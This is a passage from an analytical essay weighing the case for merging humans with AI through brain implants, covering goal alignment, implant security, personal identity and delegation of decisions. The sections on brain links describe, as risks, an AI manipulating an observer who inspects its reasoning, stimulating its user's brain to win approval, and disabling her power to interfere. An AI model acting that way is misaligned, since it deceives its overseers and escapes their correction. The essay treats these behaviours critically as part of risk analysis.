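### Whether a joined AI would share a person's goals

Supporters of merger often assume that a merged human would keep up and keep control. Strad, a recent graduate writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that if AI were part of us, its motives would be "intrinsically tied to ours", more strongly than if programmers had tried to create that tie. Strad admits that this is intuition. The reasoning seems to be that an AI joined to a person is part of her, that the parts of a person share her interests, and that the AI will therefore act in her interests.

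Connecting a brain to an AI would not by itself align their goals, because the link only transmits signals. Two rival companies can share a telephone line and remain rivals. An AI gets its goals mainly from its training, and if the training went wrong, a connection to someone's brain would give the AI more information about what she wants without giving it the same goals.

Sharing a body wouldn't be enough either. Cancer cells are part of a person and die when she does, but they still multiply and harm her. An AI might not even die with her, since it could run on other computers. Engineers could make it shut down when she died, which would give it a reason to keep her alive but not to obey her. It could keep her alive while controlling her, as a jailer does with a prisoner.

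Altman's version has the same gap. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) quotes him hoping for "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else". An AI that cared about everyone's well-being would already be mostly safe, whether or not anyone had merged with it. Altman describes the result he wants, but merging is not a way to produce it.

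In a 2017 article about Neuralink, which niplav quotes, the writer Tim Urban describes Musk's idea that the AI would feel like part of its user. She would think she had solved a problem herself when the AI had solved it for her, and she would experience any disagreement with it as an internal debate. Urban found the idea hard to accept at first, but eventually became convinced that the AI would be him.

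That might be how it felt, but a feeling of ownership isn't control, and it could make control harder. When a phone recommends a restaurant, its owner knows where the suggestion came from and can wonder who paid for it. If the same suggestion felt like a sudden craving for noodles, she would have no reason to be suspicious. niplav also rejects the limbic system comparison that Musk relies on, because the limbic system isn't an agent that is cleverer than the cortex and has different goals.

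### How a brain link might help with safety

A brain-computer interface might make AI safer in more modest ways, and niplav lists several. An AI could propose possible outcomes and learn from a person's brain signals how much she liked each one. A person with a fast link could follow the AI's reasoning as it happened and notice if it was hiding something. Engineers could remove the part of an AI that makes long-term plans, where dangerous goals would do the most damage, and have a person with an implant do that planning instead.

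The first proposal is the most practical because it needs only a device that reads the brain. Brain signals might reveal reactions that people are too polite or inattentive to report, but they would also reveal reactions that people would rather ignore. For example, a smoker trying to quit may respond strongly to a cigarette, and an AI that learned his values from that response would buy him more cigarettes. niplav doubts that the brain stores ultimate values separately from habits and plans in a form an AI could use.

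The third proposal faces the dilemma again, because a human planner would slow the AI down. The second relies on the AI not knowing how its observer thinks. niplav points out that a system that knew enough psychology could arrange its workings to manipulate the observer when she inspected them. This could also happen through an ordinary screen, but a closer connection doesn't remove the danger.

A link that writes to the brain adds much worse risks. A misaligned AI might use it to take control of its user. People are practised at resisting each other's lies, but nothing in their history has prepared them to resist an attack on their neurons. An AI meant to maximise its user's approval could also stimulate her brain until she approved, which might be easier than doing the task well. If she could interfere with the AI's plans, it would have a reason to disable that ability, however closely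 the two were joined.

niplav observes that a device that only reads the brain would avoid direct takeover. But such a device isn't merger in the sense the argument needs, so the safest kind of link is one that stops short of merger.

niplav's main objection is that most proposals for merging amount to faster interaction. As in Kitamura's model, a one-off gain would soon disappear as AI improved. Researchers who make AI more powerful could use the same implants as those who make it safer, so neither group would gain on the other. After collecting the arguments, niplav thought research on these interfaces perhaps one and a half times as valuable as before, but still preferred other approaches, such as learning to interpret what happens inside AI systems.

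The computer scientist Stuart Russell is more dismissive. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake. This isn't a complete argument, because a mistake can make surgery necessary, as when a smoker needs a lung operation. But nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so the remark is still good advice about avoiding the mistake. Russell would rather build machines that are uncertain about what people want and therefore have a reason to let people correct them.

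### Who controls the implant

Even a perfectly obedient AI might obey someone other than its user. The company that makes an implant usually has to maintain its software, which can help the user greatly, as it did when Arbaugh's threads came loose. But a company that can improve a device remotely can also make it worse, put a useful feature behind a monthly fee, or change what the AI recommends. A user who dislikes her implant can't replace it as easily as a phone, because she may need another operation.

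The company that makes an implant may also disappear. Second Sight made a retinal implant called the Argus II that gave blind people a crude form of sight. A camera in a pair of glasses sent images to an external processor, which controlled electrodes in the eye. More than 350 people received one. The firm stopped making it in 2019 and nearly collapsed in 2020. In 2022 the journalists Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* that users could no longer count on repairs or spare parts. One Dutch user's processor had broken, and Second Sight couldn't help him.

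These people had been blind before, so losing the device returned them to a condition they knew how to live with. A merged person might rely on her implant for memory or reasoning, in a job she couldn't do without it. In 2023 the ethicist Frederic Gilbert and two colleagues described an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant warned her of coming seizures. She felt that she and the device had become one. The company that made it ran out of money, and surgeons removed it although she wanted to keep it.

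Outsiders might interfere with an implant as well. In 2008 American researchers reprogrammed an implantable heart defibrillator by radio in a laboratory and made it deliver a shock. In 2017 about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States needed a software update to close a security hole. An implant joined to a powerful AI would be a more attractive target, and its user might not notice if an intruder altered her preferences.

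Governments could reduce some of these risks by requiring companies to set aside money for long-term support, publish enough about their devices for others to repair them, and let users refuse updates. But refusing an update might leave a security hole open, and someone who needs the latest AI to keep up can't refuse updates for long. Merger might protect people from depending on an AI company only by making them depend on an implant company, and in Musk's case much the same people could run both.

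### The case for fusion

Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, makes a better case for merging than Musk or Altman, because his doesn't depend on an AI acquiring its user's goals. He argues that writing changed what people were able to think, since without it they couldn't look at a thought again and could follow only short chains of reasoning. He suspects that AI will do something similar, and that a closer connection to it would help.

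He imagines everyone having an AI assistant, then the equivalent of a ten-person company, then a thousand-person one. These AI systems would serve people but also deal with one another in ways too complicated for anyone to follow in detail. On this account, people could lose their grasp on events without any AI rebelling. Ball argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to cope with so much information and invention.

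This answers part of the passenger dilemma, because a person can supervise work that she could never keep up with. A king who can't read has to believe whatever his scribes tell him. If he learns to read, he still can't read everything they write, but he can check any letter, and the scribes know he might. If fusion let people check AI's work in the same way, it could help them stay in control even though AI did nearly all of it.

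The comparison also shows how much the technology would have to do. Literacy helps the king because he can understand the letters. It would help him little if the scribes wrote in a mathematics he couldn't follow, or if he could read only through spectacles they had made. No interface has yet improved a healthy person's understanding, and a merged person's extra understanding might come from the same system she was trying to check.

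Ball's most detailed example is less reassuring than he intends. An AI reads the half-formed connections in a writer's mind, including some she isn't aware of, and within seconds produces the essay she had in mind. He thinks such a system might express her wishes better than she could. But if it got them slightly wrong, she would have to read the essay carefully to find out, and she might come to believe that she had meant it all along. The system could be a wonderful tool for a writer who already knew what she thought, but using it to settle what she ought to think would be risky.

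He also expects that headsets and earphones may be enough for fusion, and allows that people might need only a breakthrough in user interface design. This makes his prediction easier to believe but much less useful to the argument for merging, because better screens and earphones would leave the AI separate from people's minds, as books are. He worries that people who merge may outcompete those who don't, and wants governments to protect anyone who opts out and to keep data about what goes on in a person's mind private.

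Another defence is that merged humans might need to keep up only for a short time. A temporary twofold advantage in supervising AI could be decisive if it came during the months when researchers were trying to make the first superintelligence safe. niplav considers a version in which a company with a strong lead in brain interfaces supplies them only to organisations working on safety. This plan would require the interface to be ready before superintelligence, which looks unlikely, and would create the kind of monopoly that Musk wants merger to prevent.

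## Whether the merged being would still be you

Suppose an implant did let people keep up with AI and stay in control. Premise 6 of the merger argument is that the merged being would still be us, and anyone thinking of buying the implant would want to know whether that is true. Turner and Schneider (2020), in *Could You Merge With AI?*, present this as a shopping decision. It is 2045, and you walk into the Center for Mind Design, which sells brain enhancements. Human Calculator gives the buyer a savant's mathematical ability, and Zen Garden gives the buyer a Zen master's meditative states. The shop may soon offer Merge, which gradually moves all of the buyer's mental functions to the cloud over five years.

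Even if Merge is medically safe, whether you should buy it depends on what you are. Philosophers call a property essential if a thing can't lose it and still exist. A table survives losing its varnish, but not being burnt to ash. If Merge removes one of your essential properties, whoever exists at the end of the five years isn't you, no matter how intelligent they are.

### Four views of what a person is

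Turner and Schneider distinguish four views, which lead to different advice about the package.

According to brain-based materialism, you are the material of your body and brain, and your thinking can't move to anything else, so Merge would kill you. Taken literally, the view implies that you have already died, because the body constantly replaces its molecules. Susan Schneider makes this point about the body you had in first grade, in an extract from her book *Artificial You* published in Nautilus. On a more plausible version, you are a living brain, which can renew its molecules but can't turn into a data centre, so Merge would still kill you.

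Soul theories hold that you are something immaterial. On this view, you would survive merging with a machine only if your soul stayed with the new machinery, and nobody knows how to check whether it would.

You are most likely to survive the package if a psychological theory of identity is true. On the common version, you survive if your memories, beliefs and personality do, so a computer could in principle sustain you as well as a brain does. But people buy enhancements to change themselves. If a nervous, sentimental man bought Merge and Zen Garden together, the serene genius who resulted might have too little in common with him to be the same person.

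The philosophers Marya Schechtman and Anthony Rudd add that a person needs a story that connects the events of her life. On this narrative view, even a device outside the head might matter. Turner and Schneider discuss lifelogs, which take pictures throughout the day and arrange them into a story. A lifelog could help someone like Otto, the man with the notebook, keep memories he would otherwise lose. It might also weaken him as a person by replacing the story he should put together himself, although Turner and Schneider allow that such help may be harmless.

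Finally, some philosophers and Buddhists think the self is an illusion. If they are right, Merge can't end anyone's existence, and a customer can decide on other grounds, such as whether merging would make future beings happier.

### Schneider's argument

Schneider's case against radical merger can be set out in five steps:

1. A person ceases to exist if she loses an essential property.
2. For all anyone knows, a biological brain is essential to her, or a mind that doesn't change too drastically.
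3. Radical merger removes the brain and may also change the mind drastically.
4. So a person who merges radically may cease to exist, even if somebody wakes up with her memories.
5. Knowingly ending your own existence is suicide.

She concludes that radical merger could amount to suicide. In an interview with Horgan in *Who Wants to Be a Cyborg?*, she calls it "brain drain" when people replace so much of their brains with microchips that they die.

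The argument requires only that nobody can rule out brain-based materialism. Its weakest part is the word "suicide", which fits a customer who knows that Merge will end her life. A customer who wrongly expects to survive is more like somebody who takes a dangerous drug. Even so, if she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that she is her brain, she should treat Merge as an operation that kills at least 30 percent of patients.

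Few healthy people would accept that risk, but a dying person might. Schneider told Horgan that if a brain tumour were going to kill her within a month, she might take a leap of faith and try some chips. She wouldn't expect uploading to save her, because she is convinced it would only create a doppelganger.

Turner and Schneider recommend "metaphysical humility" and want regulators to make sellers explain the dispute about identity to customers, much as clinics offer counselling before a genetic test. This is sensible, but a trial of Merge couldn't show how many customers had survived the way a drug trial can eventually show how often a side effect occurs. Anyone who came out with a customer's memories would say she had survived.

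### Programs and copies

People who favour merging often reply that the mind is like software, which can move between machines without harm. Turner and Schneider object that a program is a list of instructions and, like an equation, exists at no particular place or time. A person can't be a program, because she is somewhere, time passes for her, and her thoughts cause her to act.

This shows that a person isn't a list of instructions, but supporters of uploading don't have to claim otherwise. Perhaps a person is a program while it is running, which does happen at a particular place and time. A chess program, for example, can play only while a computer is running it. But when two computers run the same program, there are two runs. If you are one particular run, copying the instructions to another machine starts a different one.

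In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case a person could have many instances, just as a book has many copies. In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Mark Walker accepts part of this. Two copies of *Middlemarch* are different objects, or tokens, but the same novel, or type. Walker thinks that uploading loses the token but preserves the type, and that this may be an acceptable trade-off. A person's friends might be happy with it, but she has more reason than they do to care whether the token survives.

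Schneider illustrates the problem with *Mindscan*, a novel by Robert Sawyer. Jake Sullivan has an inoperable brain tumour and pays a company to copy his mind into an android. He looks forward to his new life, but after the scan he is still in his old body with the tumour, while the android has his memories, possessions and legal identity. If having Jake's pattern were enough to be Jake, both of them would be Jake, and so they would be the same person. They aren't, because only one of them is about to be sent to the moon.

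The usual fix is to require an unbroken path through space and time as well as the right pattern. The man in the scanner has such a path and the android doesn't. But as Schneider points out, this requirement means that no one could survive by uploading.

*Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) explains why destroying the original person may not make the upload the same person. If a scan leaves Dave's body intact, it seems natural to say that the biological man, BioDave, is Dave and that the computer version, DigiDave, is somebody else. It is then unclear why killing BioDave would turn DigiDave into Dave. One answer is that a person survives as whoever continues him most closely, so DigiDave is Dave only if BioDave is gone. But then whether you survive depends on what happens to somebody else.

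### Egan's jewel

Greg Egan's short story *Learning to Be Me* (1995) makes the same problem harder to avoid. Everyone in it has a small computer in their skull, called the jewel, which receives the same input as the brain. A second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and corrects the jewel whenever they differ. Most people "switch" in their early thirties. Surgeons give the jewel control of the body, check for a week that its thoughts still match the brain's, and then throw the brain away.

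At 14 the narrator decides that the jewel is only a backup, like a second kidney. He thinks that as long as it stays in step with his brain, there is only one person. Two months before his operation he decides to order some apples, but his hand moves on to the next item, and he can't make his eyes look down to see why. The teacher has broken, and he realises that he is the jewel and has never controlled the body. After the switch he gains control of the body, and the man whose brain used to run it spends his last week conscious and helpless.

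Schneider wrote about the story in the *Financial Times*. In a passage quoted in the web post *Philosophy professor argues that an implanted tool like Neuralink's...*, she argues that the jewel could never be you, because your brain and consciousness exist alongside it. She thinks it is implausible that your consciousness would move to the jewel when surgeons destroy your brain.

That seems right about a device that runs in parallel and then takes over. But Merge moves functions across gradually, so there may never be two complete minds at once. The story is better evidence that nobody can settle the matter by asking people who have switched. The narrator's former wife writes that there was nothing to fear and that she is exactly who she always was, but she would have written the same letter if she had died and the jewel had taken her place. The narrator of Egan's *Closer* (1992) has identified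 with his jewel since childhood and gives up his brain without a qualm, but his confidence doesn't show whether he is right.

### Replacing the brain a little at a time

Chalmers considers gradual replacement the best way to think about whether an uploaded mind would be conscious. In this thought experiment, tiny machines replace your neurons one by one, each copying its neuron's behaviour perfectly. You would behave exactly as before, and three things could happen to your experience.

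If your neurons were replaced one by one with silicon chips, your consciousness could vanish suddenly, fade or stay. For it to vanish suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have to make a fully conscious person unconscious. If it faded, you might at some stage see in black and white while sincerely insisting that everything was as colourful as ever, and Chalmers finds it hard to believe that a rational mind could be so wrong about itself. He thinks it by far the most plausible that your consciousness would stay, and that a computer with the right organisation would therefore be conscious.

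The argument assumes that hardware can copy a neuron's contribution perfectly, which nobody has shown. Schneider proposes a "chip test" instead, in which surgeons replace tissue in an area responsible for consciousness and see whether the patient reports that something is missing. The test could reveal some faulty chips, but it would miss one that copied the neurons' behaviour perfectly without producing any experience, because the patient would say the same things either way.

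Chalmers accepts that the result could be conscious without being you, since an identical twin is conscious too. He makes a similar argument about identity, in which engineers replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month. No single month seems likely to kill him, so he should still be there after 100 months. Merge would go a little faster, averaging about 1.7 percent a month over five years. Chalmers isn't sure he would survive a procedure that destroyed his brain and started a copy, and he would hesitate to undergo it, but he is much more confident about gradual replacement.

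However, small steps can add up to a large change. A man can go bald even though no single lost hair makes him bald. Egan's narrator asks his wife whether she would still be herself if a machine took over from a small part of her brain that a stroke had destroyed, and she says of course she would. When he asks about two such machines, then ten, then a thousand, she rightly replies that it doesn't necessarily follow. Schneider has the opposite difficulty of deciding where to draw the line. She says in TNW's *Implanting AI chips in your mind could cause you to lose yourself* (2019) that a few chips wouldn't have a dire impact, but that any cut-off, whether 15 percent or 75, seems arbitrary.

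Brain surgery suggests that a person can lose much of their brain and remain the same person, so a low cut-off would be wrong. Surgeons sometimes remove or disconnect half of a child's brain to stop severe epilepsy, and people generally regard the child who wakes up as the same person. But the remaining half is still living tissue, so these cases don't show whether someone would be the same person with no living brain tissue left.

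### What people already survive

Another reply is that everyone already survives great changes. A woman of 60 has few of the beliefs or habits she had at 6, and remembers little of that year. If she survived those changes, perhaps she could survive Merge.

The 18th-century philosopher Thomas Reid used a case of this kind to argue against the theory that memory makes us who we are. In the version quoted in University of Notre Dame lecture slides, a boy is flogged for robbing an orchard, captures an enemy flag as a young officer, and later becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging and the general remembers capturing the flag, but the general has forgotten the flogging. If memory decides identity, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the theory also implies that the general isn't the boy, because he doesn't remember the flogging,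 and both can't be true.

Psychological theorists usually answer that a chain of overlapping memories is enough. On this view the general counts as the same person throughout his life, and it would help a customer who changed slowly. But it may make survival too easy, because a long enough chain could connect her to a being centuries later that had none of her memories and a very different character. She might reasonably take little comfort in being told that this being was her.

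Growing up also differs from Merge in a way that matters to Schneider, because the woman of 60 still has the same brain, even though she has changed her mind about nearly everything. So while her life is good evidence that people can survive a change of personality, it is almost no evidence that they can survive a change in what their brains are made of.

### Whether identity matters

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that people worry about the wrong thing when they ask whether a future person will be them. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) explains his view with an imaginary "hemisphere upgrade", which replaces half your brain with silicon. Parfit thought there might be no definite answer to whether the person who wakes up will be you. If someone knows all about the Norman Conquest and still asks whether England was the same nation after 1066, she is only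 asking how to use the word "same". Parfit thought personal identity was like this too, because he didn't believe in souls or anything else that would make it all-or-nothing.

Parfit concluded that what matters is how far your memories, intentions and character continue, which is a matter of degree, rather than identity. Suppose a company uploads your mind to one computer, and this counts as survival. If it uploads your mind to a second computer as well, the two uploads can't both be you, since they aren't each other, and neither has a better claim to be you. So you haven't survived. Yet it would be absurd to welcome the first upload and dread the second, since the second takes nothing away from the first.

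A customer who agrees with Parfit can ask how much of her Merge would preserve instead of whether it would kill her. But Weir argues that Parfit's view creates a dilemma for transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human limits. They want to become posthuman so that they themselves can live on, which makes sense only if identity is something deep. They think this is possible because they regard a person as a pattern, but if a person is a pattern, Parfit's argument suggests that living on matters much less than they suppose.

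Weir's dilemma is hardest on people who hope for immortality. Musk instead wants people to keep some influence in a world of superintelligence. A person who shared that aim could be satisfied if someone with her values had a say in the future, even if it wasn't her. But then she might be equally satisfied with a separate, trustworthy deputy who had her values, and she could appoint one without an operation.

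### Which kinds of merger are at risk

The objection from identity applies more to some degrees of merger than to others. Noland Arbaugh's implant reads his motor cortex and replaces none of it, so on any of the four views he is the same person he was before surgery. Turner and Schneider advise people who take the brain view seriously to let AI supplement healthy brain tissue, but never to offload its work to a machine.

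A link that also writes to the brain is less clearly safe, because it might change someone's character without removing any neurons. In 2004 the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a man whose deep brain stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. With the device off, he was rational but bedridden, and in that state he chose to have it turned on and live in a psychiatric hospital. Most people would say he was the same man in both states, but they might be less sure if a device could change someone more than this.

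| Degree of merger | If you are your brain | If you are your memories and character |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tool or cursor implant | You survive | You survive |
| Two-way link that leaves tissue intact | You survive | You survive unless it changes you too much |
| Gradual replacement of the brain | You die at some unclear point | You probably survive |
| Upload that destroys the brain | You die | You may survive, though copies cause trouble |

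The merger argument needs at least a two-way link, and Schneider's main objection doesn't apply to a link of that kind. But Chalmers writes that if we want to keep pace with machines in the long run, we will "probably have to dispense with our biological core entirely". If he is right, a merger that clearly preserves a person won't let her keep pace, and one that might let her do so might also kill her. Premises 5 and 6 would then each be plausible, but for different devices.

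Kurzweil expects that people will keep the biological part of their intelligence for some time, but that it will matter less and less. On the brain view, such a person would still be alive, but she would be a small, slow part of a system that did nearly all its thinking outside her brain.

### Whether humanity would have survived

"Us" in premise 6 can also mean humanity. Suppose the merged descendants of people alive today are as different from us as we are from *Homo erectus*, an early human species from which we probably descend. *Homo erectus* has done very well if success means having descendants who run the planet, but its wishes have no influence over what happens now. If staying relevant requires that influence, our merged descendants would have replaced us, and we wouldn't have stayed relevant.

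Unlike the evolution of *Homo erectus* into modern humans, Merge would transform living individuals, and it would do so in five years. If they survived it, some of those making decisions afterwards would remember their own schooldays and could keep promises they had made before merging. Otherwise, the world would belong to beings who mistakenly remembered having been human. So whether humanity lasts through the first generation of merger depends largely on whether individuals survive merging, which is unsettled.

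Being succeeded might not be bad. In Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024), the blogger Scott Alexander starts from a 2015 party at which Google's co-founder Larry Page called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Alexander could side with either man, depending on the successors. In his optimistic story, AIs and cyborgs settle the galaxy, make art that we couldn't follow, and remember humans fondly. In his pessimistic one, an unconscious machine turns everything into paperclips. He would want successors to be conscious, separate individuals who care about things like art and philosophy. Uploading might threaten their individuality. The Nation suggests that uploaded minds could share memories so easily that they would merge into a single hive mind.

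Alexander doubts that merged humans would be the successors. He points out that surgeons could implant swords in people's arms, but nobody wants them to. Merging with AI would mean rewiring so much of the brain that it would be unclear in what sense it was still yours. He expects that by the time anyone could merge, the human part would add nothing, and the few eccentric rich people who did it would still be behind the AIs, though slightly less so than everyone else.

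Nelson (2024) replied the next day, in *Merging with Artificial General Intelligences*, that people merge with their tools all the time. For example, he can be unsure where a café is until he sees a map. For Nelson, you have merged with something if you do worse when somebody takes it away, so merging with AI would be a matter of degree. He is right that merging comes in degrees, and the sword is a poor comparison, since plenty of people are glad to have cochlear implants. But needing a map doesn't give anyone a say in a world run by AI. A person could easily survive merging in Nelson's sense, but that sense is too loose to support premise 5.

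Alexander's last example is an alien fleet on its way to kill everyone and take the Earth. He thinks Page would want humanity to win even if the aliens were conscious, cultured and far more advanced than us. Alexander attributes this to rights to life, liberty and property, which don't depend on species, and says he would be most willing to accept replacement by AI if it didn't happen by force. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that people feel they should resist invaders because resistance deters the next invasion, and AI will replace humanity only once. That may explain where the feeling comes from, but it doesn't show that the feeling is mistaken, since people may defend themselves even if nobody will ever attack them again.

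Merger looks better in terms of consent than most other ways humanity could be succeeded, because each person could choose whether to merge. But that choice would have to be free, and Schneider told Horgan that she worries people will feel pressured to get implants to stay competitive at work or in college. Arguing for merger also puts this kind of pressure on people, because it involves warning them that they will cease to matter if they refuse.

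People also disagree about how much would be lost if everyone accepted. In a 2016 Econlib exchange about a future of "ems", computer emulations of human brains, the economist Robin Hanson discussed an event that lowered the total value of the future from 5.0 to 4.9. He called that a huge harm because the total is so large, though the loss is only 2 percent. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel takes nearly the opposite view. In *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, he argues that the most ignored long-term goal is making sure humanity remains human.

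Someone who agrees with Hanson need not worry much about premise 6, but she has less reason to insist on merging, because successors with no human part might be almost as good. If she agrees with Hoel instead, she has a strong reason to keep humans in charge, but radical merger would cause the loss she wants to prevent.

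## What delegation is, and which part of it needs human judgement

Merger could be slow to arrive, dangerous and of doubtful use, and still be people's best option. The argument for it therefore depends on premise 7, that no better option exists. The main rival view is that people should leave their brains alone, let AI do as much of the work as they like, and keep the decision about what to delegate. Whether this is a better option depends on what they delegate and whether they can make that decision well.

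### What it means to delegate

Delegating to an agent means giving it authority to carry out tasks or make decisions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) defines delegation more narrowly, as the transfer of authority to carry out tasks. That covers an AI that books your flight, but arguably not one that decides whether you should go. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, adds that delegating a job involves more than splitting it into pieces, because it also assigns responsibility and so makes somebody accountable for the outcome.

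*The Start Button Problem* (2025) distinguishes delegation from activation. Delegation transfers a particular function, and the recipient usually has to accept it in some way, while activation only sets off a system that is waiting for a command. Starting a washing machine is activation, but telling an AI agent to sort out your mother's prescriptions is much closer to delegation, because the agent has to work out what the instruction covers.

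Authority is also different from autonomy. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) treats authority as which decisions an agent may make, and autonomy as how independently it makes them. A thermostat has almost complete autonomy, but it can only turn the heating on or off. A trainee doctor may have authority to treat a wide range of patients while a senior colleague checks each decision.

Finally, an owner can lend authority to an AI agent while remaining responsible for the agent. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), Alice lets her AI agent trade up to $50,000 between two set times. The permission then expires automatically, but Alice is the agent's accountable owner throughout.

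### Four things people can give away

Suppose that Peter's mother is 84 and lives alone, two hours away from him. She has started forgetting her tablets, and last month she fell. Peter has an AI agent that can make calls, spend money and arrange services. He could give it authority over any of four things:

| What Peter gives away | What the AI does | What Peter still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | Reorders the tablets each month from a pharmacy he has chosen | How his mother gets her tablets |
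| Choosing the means | Finds a way to make sure she takes them, such as a dispenser, a daily call or a visiting nurse | That taking the tablets is what matters |
| Choosing the goal | Decides what her care should aim at, such as preventing another fall or keeping her in her own home | How much her safety and her independence are worth |
| Setting the values | Decides how to weigh her safety, her independence and Peter's own life against one another | Only whether to go on using the AI |

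Mistakes get harder to notice further down the table. If the AI orders the wrong tablets, anyone who reads the label can tell. If it picks a poor means, Peter will find out that his mother is still missing doses. But if it picks the wrong goal, everything may go to plan, and she may move into a care home, never fall again, and be lonely. People judge a means by whether it achieves the goal, and a goal by their values, so if Peter has let the AI set the values too, he may have no standard left by which to call this a mistake.

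*Self++* (2026) similarly distinguishes an AI that helps someone deliberate from one that carries out what she has decided, while she still sets the goals. In practice the boundaries are unclear. *Babysitting AI Agents* notes that AI agents interpret vague instructions, which gives them more discretion. If Peter says "look after Mum", he may have delegated all four things without meaning to. In an interview for Conn's *When Should Machines Make Decisions?* (2017), the psychologist Joshua Greene asked of flexible machines, "how do you delegate anything without delegating everything?" A manager who tells an employee to solve a problem doesn't add that he mustn't murder anyone or spend all the company's money. Even reordering tablets involves a small value judgement if the cheaper brand arrives two days later.

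Peter can deal with much of this by telling the AI to consult him before it limits his mother's freedom to keep her safe. He also has to ask whether the decision is his to delegate. If she can still decide for herself, where she lives is up to her. An efficient AI agent may make it easier for her son to overrule her.

People seem to care about these differences. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) judged separately how much work an AI should do, how far it should lead, and who should have authority over the decisions that matter most. They also valued taking part in some activities for their own sake. For example, Peter may want to phone his mother every evening to talk to her, even if an AI would remind her about her tablets more reliably. He can want this without claiming to have better judgement than the AI.

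### The decide-to-delegate principle

A committee of 12 experts led by the philosopher Luciano Floridi wrote the best-known statement of the rival view, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). The committee compared six sets of ethical principles for AI, 47 principles in all, and found that most of them matched four that doctors already use. One of the four is autonomy, the right to make decisions about one's own treatment. People willingly give up some autonomy when they use AI, whereas patients usually lose it against their will, for example when an illness affects their minds.

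In *AI4People*, Floridi and colleagues therefore propose a "decide-to-delegate" model, in which humans always keep the power to decide which decisions to take. They can give up a decision when there are overriding reasons, such as a machine being more effective, and they should be able to take it back, which the paper calls "deciding to decide again". A pilot does this by switching off the autopilot. The principle is still in use, and *Artificial autonomy and algorithmic paternalism* includes *AI4People* among the key documents in AI ethics.

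Delegating means deciding who will make other decisions. Peter, for example, decides to let the AI choose the day the tablets arrive. If the AI makes 40 small choices a week about his mother's care, that comes to about 2,000 a year, and Peter might make only five or six decisions about what it may settle by itself. The principle therefore allows a great deal of automation. It also avoids much of the trouble a merged human would have in keeping up, because the AI can work without waiting for Peter. Greene gives the example of a walking robot whose operator has decided to let it choose where each foot lands, unless that conflicts with a higher-level command.

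Greene takes the rule to mean that people should consciously choose which decisions machines make. Without that requirement, he finds it hard to see what would break the rule, since people build AI and so have in some sense delegated everything it does. People can easily fail to make a conscious choice. A customer who clicks "accept" on forty pages of terms has hardly decided anything, and a hospital can come to rely on a program's recommendations without anyone having proposed it.

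*Human-controllable AI* (2025) offers a stricter rule that grades decisions by risk. AI could have full authority over routine work such as data entry, but would need supervision for medium-risk tasks such as moderating online content. Humans would always make the final decision in the riskiest cases, such as surgical robots and autonomous weapons.

That would be easier to enforce, but risk is a poor guide to which decisions people should keep. An airbag decides within a few hundredths of a second whether to go off, and passengers would die if it had to wait for their approval. They can safely leave the decision to a machine because everyone agrees on what an airbag is for. Choosing the music for a funeral carries almost no risk, yet most families would want to do it themselves. Decide-to-delegate handles both cases better because it requires only that people choose who decides.

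The principle doesn't define an overriding reason, and the committee requires only that people can take a decision back "in principle". If the AI has managed Peter's mother's care for five years and he no longer knows her doctor's name, he may be unable to use that power. Taking back authority also doesn't undo what the AI did with it. Peter can cancel the AI's access to the bank account in a minute, but that won't return his mother's house if the AI has already sold it.

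The principle also leaves open which decisions to keep. Taken literally, it would let Peter hand over even his values, as long as he could take them back later. But he would then be judging the AI by standards it had given him, and would rarely see a reason to take anything back. Being able to reverse a delegation is therefore useful only to someone who has kept enough of his own values to know when to do it.

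### Weizenbaum on deciding and choosing

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. Its most famous script imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning users' statements into questions. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. In 1976 he published a book arguing that computers ought not to do some tasks, even if they can.

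Just Tech's summary of *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains Joseph Weizenbaum's distinction between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a kind of computation, so people can program it. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take in emotions and compare unlike things without first turning them into numbers. An AI can decide which care home within 20 miles has a vacancy and fits the family's budget, but choosing whether Peter's mother should leave the house where she brought up her children takes judgement.

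Weizenbaum accepted that computers could make judicial and psychiatric decisions, and that some might be correct. He objected that computers would reach these decisions "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", wrote a hostile review and couldn't see what was wrong with machine psychotherapy if it cured people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) answered that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders. He feared that patients who confided in a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects. He set no limit on how intelligent computers might become, but thought their experience of the world would always differ from ours, which would make their intelligence alien to some human concerns.

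Weizenbaum's claim that machines can't do what he called judgement no longer seems safe. Present AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing, including many accounts of moving a parent into a home, and they can discuss such a decision sensibly without assigning numbers. His fear about patients may also be unfounded for many of the people who now confide in chatbots.

His view that some decisions should stay with people doesn't depend on machines making them badly, though. It is most convincing when someone cares who makes the decision. Peter's mother might agree to move after a long and difficult talk with her son, but resent the same move if a program had arranged it. In the same reply, Weizenbaum said that people don't need expert guidance on moral questions, which goes too far. Peter could learn a lot from a nurse who had seen fifty families go through this, and still make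 the choice himself.

### Chang on hard choices

The philosopher Ruth Chang gives a different reason for keeping some choices for humans. She thinks two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they aren't equally good, and she calls such options "on a par". In *Human in the Loop!*, she explains that each option is usually better in some respects, and neither is at least as good as the other overall. Her examples include becoming a physician or an architect, and living in the country or the city.

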